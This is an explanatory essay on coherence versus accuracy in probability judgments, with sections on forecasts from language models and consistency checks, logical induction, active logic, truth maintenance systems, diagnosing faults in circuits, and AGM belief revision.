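In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, the psychologists Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) suspected that studies like this one were too weak to detect a link. They chose the poker game Texas hold'em because they could calculate the true probabilities and some people have years of practice. In this game, the dealer turns up three shared cards, called the flop. The participants were 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts from an online forum for professional players.

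Participants estimated how many of 1,000 flops would fit a description, such as three cards of the same suit. The descriptions came in groups of three that covered every possibility without overlapping, so the three estimates should have added up to 1,000. Incoherence was measured by how far their sum was from 1,000, and inaccuracy by how far the estimates were from the true figures. Participants answered three groups of questions about cards and three equivalent groups about coloured balls in an urn. They had at most 60 seconds per question, to discourage them from calculating or searching for the answer.

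A person who gets every answer right is automatically coherent, so comparing coherence and accuracy on the same answers would produce a correlation even among people who were guessing. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared coherence on one group of questions with accuracy on another. With six groups, this gave 30 correlations for each type of participant. Of these, 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts, and none was significantly negative. The experts were more coherent and more accurate than everyone else.

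The group's other measures of incoherence did not correlate very strongly with inaccuracy. One was how often people rated a narrow category as more probable than a wider one that contained it. Its average correlation with inaccuracy was 0.14 for novices, 0.18 for occasional players and 0.24 for experts, and only the experts' figure was clearly above zero.

Zhu and colleagues explain the link by supposing that people imagine a few cases and count how many fit. If M of N imagined cases fit, the model's estimate is

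(M + 1) / (N + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull estimates towards one half when there are few cases to go on. For three descriptions that cover every possibility, the estimates add up on average to (N + 3)/(N + 2), which is about 1.33 for someone who imagines one case per question and about 1.08 for someone who imagines ten. Imagining more cases therefore makes people more coherent, and it also makes each estimate more accurate, but neither quality causes the other.

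When the group simulated Berg's study with this model, the expected correlation was only 0.086, and a study of that size had a 21% chance of detecting it, so the earlier null result is unsurprising. But a correlation that small would also make coherence almost useless for picking out the better-informed economists. Zhu and colleagues expect the correlation to be strong in some tasks and weak in others. Their own experiment used a game with fixed odds, and the experts were volunteers. Of the 906 people who responded to the forum's link, 306 finished.

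Research on forecasting world events provides similar evidence. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) compared 67 "superforecasters", who had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in forecasting tournaments, with 90 other forecasters and 186 students on five problems about Bayes's rule. The superforecasters did best on all five. On a problem about a test for cracks in engine parts, 46% of them were right, compared with 19% of the other forecasters and 6% of the students. But the superforecasters were also more intelligent and motivated than most forecasters, so the comparison does not show that coherence made them accurate.

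### Giving coherent judges more weight

Even if coherence does not cause accuracy, it could help people decide whom to trust. When several people estimate a probability, averaging their answers often works well. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether giving more weight to coherent people improves the average.

They measured each person's incoherence by the distance between their answers and the nearest coherent ones. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, it is the distance to 0.5 and 0.5, or about 0.14. One of their formulas for the weight is

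weight = e^(−β × distance)

where a larger β punishes incoherence more severely. With β = 10, the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 gets about a quarter of the weight of a coherent person, and with β = 100 less than a millionth. Before averaging, the group also replaced everyone's answers with the nearest coherent ones, so that any further gain came from the weights.

They applied this to data from two earlier studies. In the first, 58 students answered questions on 60 topics, such as how likely it was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The best settings reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with equal weights. In the second, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they had received, and the error fell by up to 38.0%.

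The larger figure is less impressive than it looks because, in the turtle task, Bayes's rule and the given statistics determine the right answers, so coherence and accuracy are nearly the same thing. The Moon questions are a better test because people can be coherent without knowing who walked there first. On these questions, weighting helped most when related questions were far apart. People who knew the answer were coherent without trying, while guessers had forgotten their earlier guesses. When related questions came together, guessers could make their answers fit, so coherence was a poorer sign of knowledge.

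Weighting by coherence helped much less when the group measured coherence on questions other than those whose answers it was averaging. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* also reports a smaller benefit on unrelated questions. Coherence on a topic therefore seems to reflect knowledge of that topic more than general talent. However, four people in the turtle study were coherent but badly wrong because they answered 50% to everything, and severe weighting sometimes gave them most of the influence. The reported gains are also best cases, which Collins and colleagues found by trying many settings on the same data.

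### Language models that forecast

People now ask language models for probabilities of future events. Users may have to wait years to find out whether a forecast was accurate, but they can check at once whether several forecasts are coherent (computer scientists usually say "consistent"). Zhu and Griffiths found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that the models of early 2024 made errors much like those people make, and that larger models made smaller errors.

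Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks to test whether coherence predicts accuracy. One check is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Another is that the chance that a candidate wins the nomination, multiplied by their chance of winning the election if nominated, equals the chance that they win both. The group applied the checks to forecasters built on eight language models and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores (their average squared error) on questions whose answers were known.

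The checks varied widely in usefulness. On questions from prediction websites, incoherence correlated with inaccuracy at 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.60 for the check on opposites. On questions from news articles, these figures were 0.71 and −0.36. For all ten checks together, the correlation was 0.62 on the prediction website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Part of the correlation may exist only because stronger models are better at everything.

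Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more coherent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question, so developers who reward coherence alone could end up with a useless forecaster.

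Newer models do well on simple consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet (2025)* reports excellent scores for most of the models tested on two such checks, for example whether a model considers a bitcoin price above $220,000 no more likely than one above $200,000. More thorough tests still find errors. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate session. They computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit of total stake. For credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, this measure is 0.10, because the bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.20 on a total stake of 2.

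The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to about 0.2 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But accuracy varied much less than coherence did. The Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied a hundredfold. Coherence also depended on the wording of the question. Irrelevant details could make the same model ten times less coherent, and adding a news headline about the company also reduced its coherence.

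Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested whether making forecasts coherent can also make them more accurate. They started with GPT-5.1, which searched the web before forecasting. For each question, a second model wrote related ones, such as the opposite event or a wider version of the same event, and GPT-5.1 answered those too. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read all the answers, together with the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts. They compared this method with several others on 1,587 new questions:

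| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "probabilities add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Revising forecasts in the light of the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking a language model to revise without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation improved accuracy little or not at all. Replacing a set of related forecasts with the nearest coherent set cannot make the set less accurate overall, but it can make a particular forecast worse. For example, if rain and no rain are each given a probability of 0.6 and it rains, changing both to 0.5 improves the forecast of no rain but worsens the forecast of rain. The change also doesn't depend on the reasons for each number. If the 0.6 for rain came from a good weather report and the 0.6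 for no rain was a careless guess, it would be better to keep the first and change the second to 0.4. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the reasoning to work out which numbers to change.

### Logical induction

Some incoherence is unavoidable. Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic is also certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. No program can do this, because no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from the axioms. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth decimal digit of π can sensibly have a credence of 0.1 that it is 7.

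In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard that a program can meet. They imagined a market in which a program sets daily prices for tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays 1 if its statement is true, and its price is the program's credence in that statement. Another program proves theorems one by one. Traders buy and sell tickets at the day's prices. Each trader is an efficient program, meaning that its computing time on day n is polynomial in n.

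A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if the theorems proved so far do not rule it out. The credences meet what Garrabrant and colleagues call the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them.

The criterion allows incoherence on any particular day. Suppose the program gives a statement and its negation credences of 0.6 each. A trader who sells a ticket on each collects 1.20 and pays out 1, for a guaranteed gain of 0.20. One such gain, or a thousand, does not violate the criterion. But if the two credences added up to 1.2 on infinitely many days, a trader could watch for those days and sell both tickets each time, gaining without limit and without risk. The sum must therefore approach 1. Similarly, the people who reversed their preferences in the trading experiments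 lost some money before they largely stopped making the mistake.

To prove that a program can meet the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues described one that does. It lists all the efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into a single trader in which each has a small share. Every day, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. If any one trader could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

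Credences that meet the criterion converge over time to coherent values. If an efficient program can generate an endless list of theorems, the credences in them approach 1 as the list goes on, even if the proofs become so long that the theorem-proving program falls further and further behind in proving them. For a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the credence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

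These guarantees concern only the long run, so they don't limit how incoherent the credences may be on a given day or how many days pass before a gap closes. The program in the proof is also far too slow for practical use, since it has to consider more and more traders and search for prices that defeat them all.

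## Tracing a contradiction to the premise that caused it

Anyone who finds a contradiction among their beliefs can conclude that at least one of those beliefs is false, but not which one. The discovery helps only if they take it as a sign of error.

### Popper on refusing to accept contradictions

Some followers of Hegel held that contradictions push thought forward and that people should therefore accept them. In his 1940 paper "What Is Dialectic?", Karl Popper agreed that contradictions lead to progress, but argued that they do so only because people refuse to accept them. A physicist whose instrument shows a different reading from the one a theory predicts looks for a mistake, because the two cannot both be right. If the physicist accepted both, there would be no reason to change anything. And if people accepted contradictions in general, critics could no longer object to a theory by showing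 that it contradicts itself or the evidence.

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter fits this account. The navigators' orbit calculations disagreed with one another, but this did not help them because they never resolved the disagreement.

Popper's argument works against accepting contradictions in general, but it is weaker against someone who accepts a few for stated reasons. A dialetheist who thinks the liar sentence is both true and false can still treat two conflicting records about Ana's department as a mistake and look for it. The argument also doesn't require anyone to remove a contradiction immediately, as long as somebody regards it as something still to be resolved.

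### The Duhem problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction from it, they also need assumptions about their instruments, the conditions of the experiment and other laws of physics. Suppose that a hypothesis H and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply an observation O, and that the physicists observe not-O. All that follows is

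not-(H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ)

At least one of these statements is false, but the physicists can restore consistency by giving up either H or one of the assumptions. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem.

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to work out which premise was false when a planet's motion contradicted their calculations. Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the calculations. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravitation, so in this case Newton's law was at fault. The two contradictions had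 the same logical form, and astronomers needed further observations and, for Mercury, a new theory to find the false premise in each.

### How people notice contradictions

People have to notice that something is wrong before they can look for a false premise. In *Robinson Crusoe*, the hero takes off his clothes, swims out to his wrecked ship and fills his pockets with biscuit. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto point out in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* that readers miss contradictions like this when enough text separates the details.

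According to one theory, people test a set of statements by trying to imagine a situation in which all of them are true. They build the situation from the first statement and adjust it to fit each later one. If this works, they judge the statements consistent, and otherwise inconsistent. People should therefore make more mistakes when the first situation they imagine does not fit and they have to go back and try another.

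One experiment used descriptions like this:

- The chair is saleable exactly when it is elegant.
- It is elegant exactly when it is stable.
- It has at least one of two qualities, being saleable and being stable.

These statements bring to mind a chair with all three qualities, which fits the last statement. In a harder version, the chair was unsaleable exactly when it was inelegant, and inelegant exactly when it was unstable. This is logically equivalent to the first two statements above, but it brings to mind a chair with none of the three qualities, which does not fit the last statement. Participants were right 97% of the time when the situation that first came to mind fitted the last statement, and 39% of the time when it did not. The researchers used negative words equally often in both kinds of problem, so the negatives do not explain the difference.

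The theory also predicts a particular kind of mistake. When people imagine a situation, they tend to represent what is true in it and forget what is false. Consider these two statements, where "or else" means that exactly one of the alternatives holds:

- The tray is portable, or else it is not both beautiful and heavy.
- The tray is portable and not beautiful.

The two statements are inconsistent. A tray that is not beautiful cannot be both beautiful and heavy, so if the second statement is true, both alternatives in the first hold, and "or else" rules that out. People tend to imagine a portable tray, see no clash with the second statement and call the pair consistent.

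Participants correctly judged 27% of the problems in which forgetting what is false leads to the wrong answer, compared with 86% of similar problems in which it does no harm. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the errors were systematic. Only 11 of the 459 participants went against the trend. The mistakes persisted when the researchers replaced "or else" with an explicit instruction that only one of the assertions was true. Participants overlooked contradictions in some problems and saw nonexistent ones in others.

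The problems were puzzles designed to mislead, so the results show where people go wrong but not how often they do so in ordinary life. Sommer and Lombrozo's participants had a simpler difficulty. They contradicted themselves about whales because they did not think of the relevant beliefs together.

People may hold on to a premise even when strong evidence contradicts it. After the explosion at Chernobyl, firemen showed the engineers lumps of graphite, a material that belongs inside the reactor. This should have made the engineers doubt their premise that the reactor was intact. According to Johnson-Laird and colleagues, they still did not believe that the reactor had been destroyed, and this made the disaster worse.

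### Active logic

A program can compare its stored statements more reliably than a person can. It cannot work out everything that follows from them, but it can watch for direct contradictions, both P and not-P, and react when one appears. The computer scientist Don Perlis and his colleagues designed active logic to do this. An ordinary logic determines a final set of conclusions from fixed premises. As the University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* explains, active logic instead follows a program's beliefs as they change from one short time step to the next, and keeps a history of the reasoning.

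Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, give rules that include these:

- If P and not-P are both present at one step, record at the next step that there was a contradiction about P.
- Carry a belief over to the next step only if its negation is not present.
- From P and "if P then Q", infer Q at the next step, unless the negation of either premise is present.

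Suppose a program starts with P, Q and "if Q then not-P". The contradiction is hidden, and the program reasons as if there were none. One step later it has derived not-P, so it holds both P and not-P. It may not use either as a premise for the third rule, and at the next step it records the contradiction and carries neither statement over. Anderson and colleagues prove that explosion is not a sound rule in this logic.

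Perlis, in *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, imagines a robot called Roberta, which has a piece of paper with the combination of a lock on it. The robot dials the number several times and the lock stays shut. It now has four beliefs:

1. This number is written on the paper.
2. The lock's combination opens the lock.
3. The number on the paper is the lock's combination.
4. The number on the paper does not open the lock.

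Beliefs 2 and 3 imply that the number on the paper opens the lock, which contradicts belief 4. Belief 1 plays no part in the contradiction, so at least one of beliefs 2, 3 and 4 is false. The robot can test belief 4 by dialling again with more care. It may then decide that the lock works, which would leave belief 3 as the false one. Someone may have copied the number wrongly, or rain may have smudged the ink. The real combination may still be similar to the one on the paper, so the robot could try a few variations.

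The rules of active logic don't find the false premise by themselves. They set aside both "the number opens the lock" and its negation, but they leave beliefs 2 and 3 in place, from which the robot immediately infers the first statement again. It recovers the observation that contradicts this statement only if it dials again. Without further rules, the robot would therefore keep the false conclusion and lose the true observation. To avoid this, it has to treat the recorded contradiction as a reason to question the premises behind the conclusion.

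Perlis objects to keeping each new belief in a waiting area until the program has checked it against the old ones. This would keep contradictions out of the main store, but the old belief may be the wrong one, in which case it belongs in the waiting area too. And a program cannot identify which old beliefs to move there until it has found the conflict. Perlis also concedes that a store full of contradictions on every topic would be very hard to sort out, because the robot would have no reliable beliefs to judge the others by. The robot can investigate the number on the paper because it does not doubt its own fingers or eyesight.

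### Keeping a record of reasons

To find the premises behind a conclusion, a program has to remember how it reached the conclusion. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside a reasoning program and stores the reasons for each of its conclusions. Suppose that a program is helping someone buy paint on a Sunday, and that it makes two assumptions:

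- W: the shop's website is up to date.
- N: the neighbour remembers the shop correctly.

The website gives the shop's address as Mill Street and says that it opens on Sundays. The neighbour also remembers it as being on Mill Street, says that it sells blue paint, and says that it is always shut on Sundays. The program records what each conclusion rests on:

| Conclusion | Assumptions it rests on |
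|---|---|
| The shop is on Mill Street | W alone, or N alone |
| The shop is open today | W |
| The shop sells blue paint | N |
| The shop is shut today | N |
| Blue paint is on sale there today | W and N together |

The shop cannot be both open and shut, and the program can use its records to trace this contradiction to W and N. If the program gives up W, it withdraws "the shop is open today" and "blue paint is on sale there today", because it has no other reason for them. It keeps "the shop is on Mill Street", which also rests on the neighbour's memory, and "the shop sells blue paint", which never depended on the website. If someone later confirms that the website is right, the program can restore the conclusions that rested on W without working them out again.

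The records also save effort when a program searches many combinations of choices. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, illustrates this with a puzzle about three unknowns, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. The program does a long calculation on each unknown. The results for x and y must differ, and so must the results for y and z. Testing all eight combinations separately takes 24 long calculations. A program that makes one choice at a time and undoes the latest one whenever it meets a contradiction needs only 14.

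Changing the latest choice first is still wasteful. Suppose the program has chosen 0 for x, y and z, and finds that the results for x and y are the same. Its latest choice was z, so it changes z to 1, which cannot remove the contradiction. A program that records its reasons can trace the contradiction to x = 0 and y = 0. It goes back to y and never tries that pair again, whatever the value of z. It also keeps the results of its earlier calculations. According to de Kleer, eight of the 14 calculations are easy to avoid.

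A program like Doyle's has to keep its current beliefs consistent, so it gives up W or N before going on. De Kleer's version removes this requirement. It labels each conclusion with every smallest set of assumptions from which the conclusion follows, as in the table, and stores {W, N} as a conflict set, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. (De Kleer's term is "nogood".) Only "blue paint is on sale there today" loses all its support, because it needs both assumptions. The program can still work out what follows if the website is right and what follows if the neighbour is right, and compare the two. To check whether a conclusion holds under a set of assumptions, it only has to check whether that set contains one of the conclusion's labels.

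The extra work is worthwhile when a program needs to examine a good share of the possible solutions. A program that needs only one solution may gain little by keeping track of the others. De Kleer developed the method partly because he had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits, where several incompatible explanations remain possible at once.

### Finding the faulty part of a circuit

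De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, used conflict sets to build a program that locates faults. Their main example is a small circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2:

| Part | Numbers it receives | Output it should give |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 and 2 | X = 6 |
| M2 | 2 and 3 | Y = 6 |
| M3 | 2 and 3 | Z = 6 |
| A1 | X and Y | F = 12 |
| A2 | Y and Z | G = 12 |

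A technician measures the two final outputs and finds that F is 10 and G is 12. The suspect premises are five assumptions, one for each part, that the part works.

One conflict set, {M1, M2, A1}, follows directly from the wrong output. If all three parts work, then X is 6, Y is 6 and F is 12. But F is 10, so at least one of them is faulty.

It may seem that G gives no information, since its value is the expected one. But the program can also reason backwards from an output to an input, which gives a conflict that does not involve M2:

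1. If M1 works, X is 6.
2. If A1 works too, Y must be 4, because F is 10 and X is 6.
3. If M3 works, Z is 6.
4. If A2 works too, G is 4 + 6 = 10.

G is 12, so M1, M3, A1 and A2 cannot all be working, which gives the conflict set {M1, M3, A1, A2}. Both conflict sets are minimal, meaning that if any part is removed from either one, the remaining parts could all be working. Adding parts to a conflict set always gives another conflict set, so the program needs to store only the minimal ones.

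*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of parts such that the contradiction disappears if those parts are faulty and all the others work. A set is minimal if no part can be dropped from it, so the same contradiction can have both a one-part and a two-part diagnosis. The parts outside a diagnosis correspond to a repair of a database.

Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict set. The main idea of the proof is that if a proposed diagnosis contains no part from some conflict set, all the parts in that set are assumed to work, and the contradiction remains. If it contains at least one part from every conflict set, the parts assumed to work don't include any whole conflict set, so they can all be working.

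For the circuit, A1 belongs to both conflict sets, and so does M1. Each is a diagnosis by itself. A diagnosis that contains neither of them must include M2, the only other member of {M1, M2, A1}. It must also include M3 or A2 to cover the other conflict set. There are therefore four diagnoses:

- {A1}: the adder gives 10 when it should give 12.
- {M1}: the multiplier gives 4, and 4 + 6 = 10.
- {M2, M3}: M2 gives 4, which makes F 10, and M3 gives 8, which brings G back to 12.
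- {M2, A2}: M2 gives 4, which makes F 10, and A2 gives 12 when it should give 4 + 6 = 10.

Engineers who assumed that only one part could be faulty would have found the first two and missed the others.

Logic alone has not narrowed the possibilities much. Each of the five parts may be working or faulty, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of faulty parts. The observations rule out only five of them: no fault, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 with A2. The other 27 are the four diagnoses and every larger set that contains one of them, including the set of all five parts.

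### Choosing what to measure next

Some of these possibilities are much more likely than others. De Kleer and Williams suppose that each part is faulty with probability 0.01, independently of the rest. The probability that A1 is the only faulty part is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. The probability that M2 and M3 are the only faulty parts is 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller.

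These are the probabilities before anyone takes a measurement. Afterwards, the program discards the sets that the measurements have ruled out and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. The 27 remaining sets had a total probability of about 0.0201, so the probability that only A1 is faulty rises to 0.0096/0.0201, or 0.478. The probability that only M1 is faulty rises to the same value. This calculation treats the 27 sets alike, although some predict the observed values and others merely allow them. De Kleer and Williams report that this simplification rarely affects how many measurements the program needs.

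The program now has to choose between measuring X, Y and Z inside the circuit. It measures its own uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

where each p is the probability of one of the remaining sets. Entropy is highest when all the sets are equally likely and is 0 when one of them is certain. For each possible measurement, the program works out what the entropy would be after each result, and averages these figures using the probabilities of the results. It then recommends the measurement with the lowest average.

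The best point to measure here is X. If A1 is the only faulty part, X is 6, and if M1 is the only faulty part, X is 4. Measuring Y or Z would do little to distinguish these two cases, because Y and Z should both be 6 in either case. On de Kleer and Williams's scale, where 0 is a perfect measurement and 1 is a useless one, X scores 0.28, Y 0.94 and Z 0.97.

The same calculation gives sensible advice about simpler devices. Suppose four inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, are connected in a row, and the last output is wrong. The program recommends measuring in the middle, which roughly halves the number of suspects. If the first inverter's fault probability is 0.025 instead of 0.01, the program recommends measuring just after that inverter.

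Measuring X gives 6. This contradicts the suggestion that M1 alone is faulty, and the probability that only A1 is faulty rises to 0.942. A technician might well replace A1 at this point, since de Kleer and Williams mention 0.9 as a possible threshold for stopping. But in their example A1 works. They had chosen an unusual double fault, in which M2's output is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high, so that the two errors cancel at G. Two more measurements reveal this:

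| Latest measurement | Sets of faulty parts still possible | Most probable sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | No fault: 0.951 |
| F = 10 | 28 | A1, M1 or M2 alone: 0.323 each |
| G = 12 | 27 | A1 or M1 alone: 0.478 each |
| X = 6 | 22 | A1 alone: 0.942 |
| Y = 4 | 12 | M2 with A2, or M2 with M3: 0.488 each |
| Z = 6 | 8 | M2 with A2: 0.970 |

When Y turns out to be 4, M2 must be faulty, because it should have given 6. A1 is no longer especially suspect, since 6 + 4 is 10. But G is 12, so something else must be wrong. If A2 works, Z has to be 8, which would make M3 faulty. The last measurement shows that Z is 6, so A2 is faulty. A1, M1 and M3 each still have a 0.01 probability of being faulty, because a broken part can happen to give the right answer for one set of inputs.

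The probability of 0.942 that A1 alone was faulty was reasonable given the evidence at the time. It left a probability of nearly 0.06 for other diagnoses, and one of those was correct. De Kleer and Williams advise a higher threshold where a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. In this circuit, one more measurement lowered the probability that A1 was faulty to 0.01.

The method becomes harder to use as devices grow, because each extra part doubles the number of possible sets of faults. Even the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially in the worst case. De Kleer and Williams expect that in practice the work will grow only with the square or cube of the number of possible faults, because one, two or three faulty parts usually explain the symptoms. They also suggest treating groups of parts as single units and looking inside a unit only when there is reason to suspect it.

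### What the diagnosis takes for granted

The program can trace the contradiction to particular parts because its users have already decided which premises to trust. The wiring diagram, the rules of arithmetic and the technician's readings are fixed, and only the five assumptions about the parts are open to doubt. If F was really 12 and the technician misread it, the program would produce the same four diagnoses for a working circuit.

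De Kleer and Williams distinguish two ways to explain a contradiction between prediction and observation. Engineers repairing a device assume its description is correct and look for the fault in the device, while scientists developing a theory assume the world is correct and look for the fault in their description of it. The same contradiction therefore leads to different suspects, so the method narrows down a list of suspects but does not solve Duhem's problem of where the list should come from.

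It also assumes that each part behaves the same way throughout, which rules out loose connections that come and go, and that measuring the circuit does not disturb it. The probabilities assume that parts fail independently. If one power surge could damage both M2 and A2, their joint failure would be much more likely than calculated, and the program should have given it more weight earlier.

The most serious danger is a cause that nobody put on the list. Suppose that all five parts work, but the wire that carries Y to A1 is damaged, so that A1 receives 4 when M2 sends 6. F is then 10 and G is 12, as before. The technician measures X, then Y at M2, and finds that both are 6. According to the program's description, A1 has received 6 and 6 and produced 10, so the program concludes with certainty, but wrongly, that A1 is faulty. It has assigned the true explanation a probability of zero, like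 the reasoner who never considered that the coin might be fair.

If the wire had been on the list, it would have belonged to both conflict sets and so would have been a diagnosis by itself from the start. De Kleer and Williams's method allows the wire to be listed, since the assumptions can concern connections as well as parts.

The technician can still find out that the list was too short. Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists exactly when the description of the system is consistent with the observations. If the technician replaces A1 with an adder known to work and F is still 10, the description and the observations contradict each other no matter which of the remaining parts are faulty. No diagnosis exists, so the technician has to question the wiring diagram or the readings.

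## Choosing which belief to give up

When no faulty part explains a technician's readings, the technician has to doubt something they hadn't suspected. People are often in this position, because almost any of their beliefs might be the false one. Belief revision means changing a set of beliefs to take in new information that contradicts it. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the most influential theory of belief revision, known to logicians as AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where repealing one rule can mean repealing others that imply it.

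### Gärdenfors's black swan

Gärdenfors introduced the problem with a database that contains four statements:

1. The bird caught in the trap is a swan.
2. The bird comes from Sweden.
3. Sweden is part of Europe.
4. All European swans are white.

Together they imply that the bird in the trap is white. Then somebody looks, and the bird is black.

Removing one or more of the four statements restores consistency, which gives 15 possibilities. Most of these remove more than necessary. If the user gives up only one statement, there is no logical reason to prefer any of the four resulting explanations: the bird may be some other species, it may have come from Australia (where swans are black), Sweden may lie outside Europe, or some European swans may not be white.

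The user also has to decide which implications of a statement to keep when they give it up. "All European swans are white" implies "all European swans except the one in the trap are white", which is compatible with that bird being black. It also implies the more cautious "all European swans except some Swedish ones are white". Someone who drops the generalisation may want to keep one of these weaker statements.

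### What the AGM postulates require

AGM represents a person's beliefs by a belief set, which contains everything that follows from it. Nobody believes infinitely many statements, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading the set as what a person is committed to believing. The theory has three operations. Expansion adds a statement and everything that then follows. Contraction removes a statement, along with enough others that it no longer follows. Revision adds a statement while keeping the set consistent, and the Levi identity defines it by means of the other two:

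K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

Here K is the belief set, * is revision, ÷ is contraction and + is expansion. If p is "the bird is not white", the user first removes "the bird is white" and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it, and then adds p. Adding p first would produce a contradiction, and by explosion the set would contain every statement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates for revision:

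- Closure: the revised set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: it contains the new statement.
- Inclusion: it contains nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs and the new statement together.
- Vacuity: if the new statement is compatible with the old beliefs, revision is the same as expansion.
- Consistency: the revised set is consistent unless the new statement contradicts itself.
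- Extensionality: logically equivalent statements lead to the same revision.

Two supplementary postulates together require that revising by "p and q" give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, as long as q is compatible with the result of the first step.

These conditions are weaker than they seem. In the case of the swan, the old beliefs and the new one contradict each other, so together they imply everything. Inclusion therefore rules nothing out, and Vacuity does not apply. Someone who saw the black bird could give up every belief except "the bird is not white" and its consequences, and still satisfy all the postulates. Logicians have therefore proposed further conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

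The Recovery postulate for contraction was meant to prevent needless losses, but it can also restore beliefs that no longer have any support. It requires that a person who removes a belief and then adds it back regains everything they believed before. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. They then learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under Recovery, they must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although their only source for this was the novel. This happens because the beliefs left after the contraction still include "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", which followed from the original beliefs.

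### How entrenchment settles the choice

Gärdenfors proposed that people rank their beliefs by entrenchment, or how reluctantly they would give each one up. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first, because nobody can give up the second and consistently keep the first. "P and Q" is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of P and Q, since giving it up requires giving up only one of them. Logical truths are the most entrenched, and statements the person does not believe are the least.

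Suppose the user is most sure that Sweden is in Europe, then that the bird is a swan, then that it comes from Sweden, and least sure that all European swans are white. Only these four statements support "the bird is white", so it is as entrenched as the weakest of them. When the user gives up "the bird is white", the rule is to keep another belief B if "the bird is white or B" is more entrenched than "the bird is white".

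1. "The bird is white or it is a swan" follows from "it is a swan", so it is at least as entrenched as "it is a swan".
2. "It is a swan" is more entrenched than "the bird is white", so it stays.
3. By the same reasoning, the statements about the bird's origin and about Sweden stay.
4. All four statements cannot stay, because they imply that the bird is white, so the generalisation goes.

If the statement that the bird is Swedish came from a smudged label, the user might rank that statement lowest. They would then conclude that the bird is not Swedish and keep believing that all European swans are white.

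Logicians have proved that a contraction can be obtained from such a ranking exactly when it satisfies the six basic and two supplementary postulates for contraction. Anyone who follows all eight therefore behaves as if they had a ranking, but the postulates don't specify which ranking it should be.

### Refusing new information

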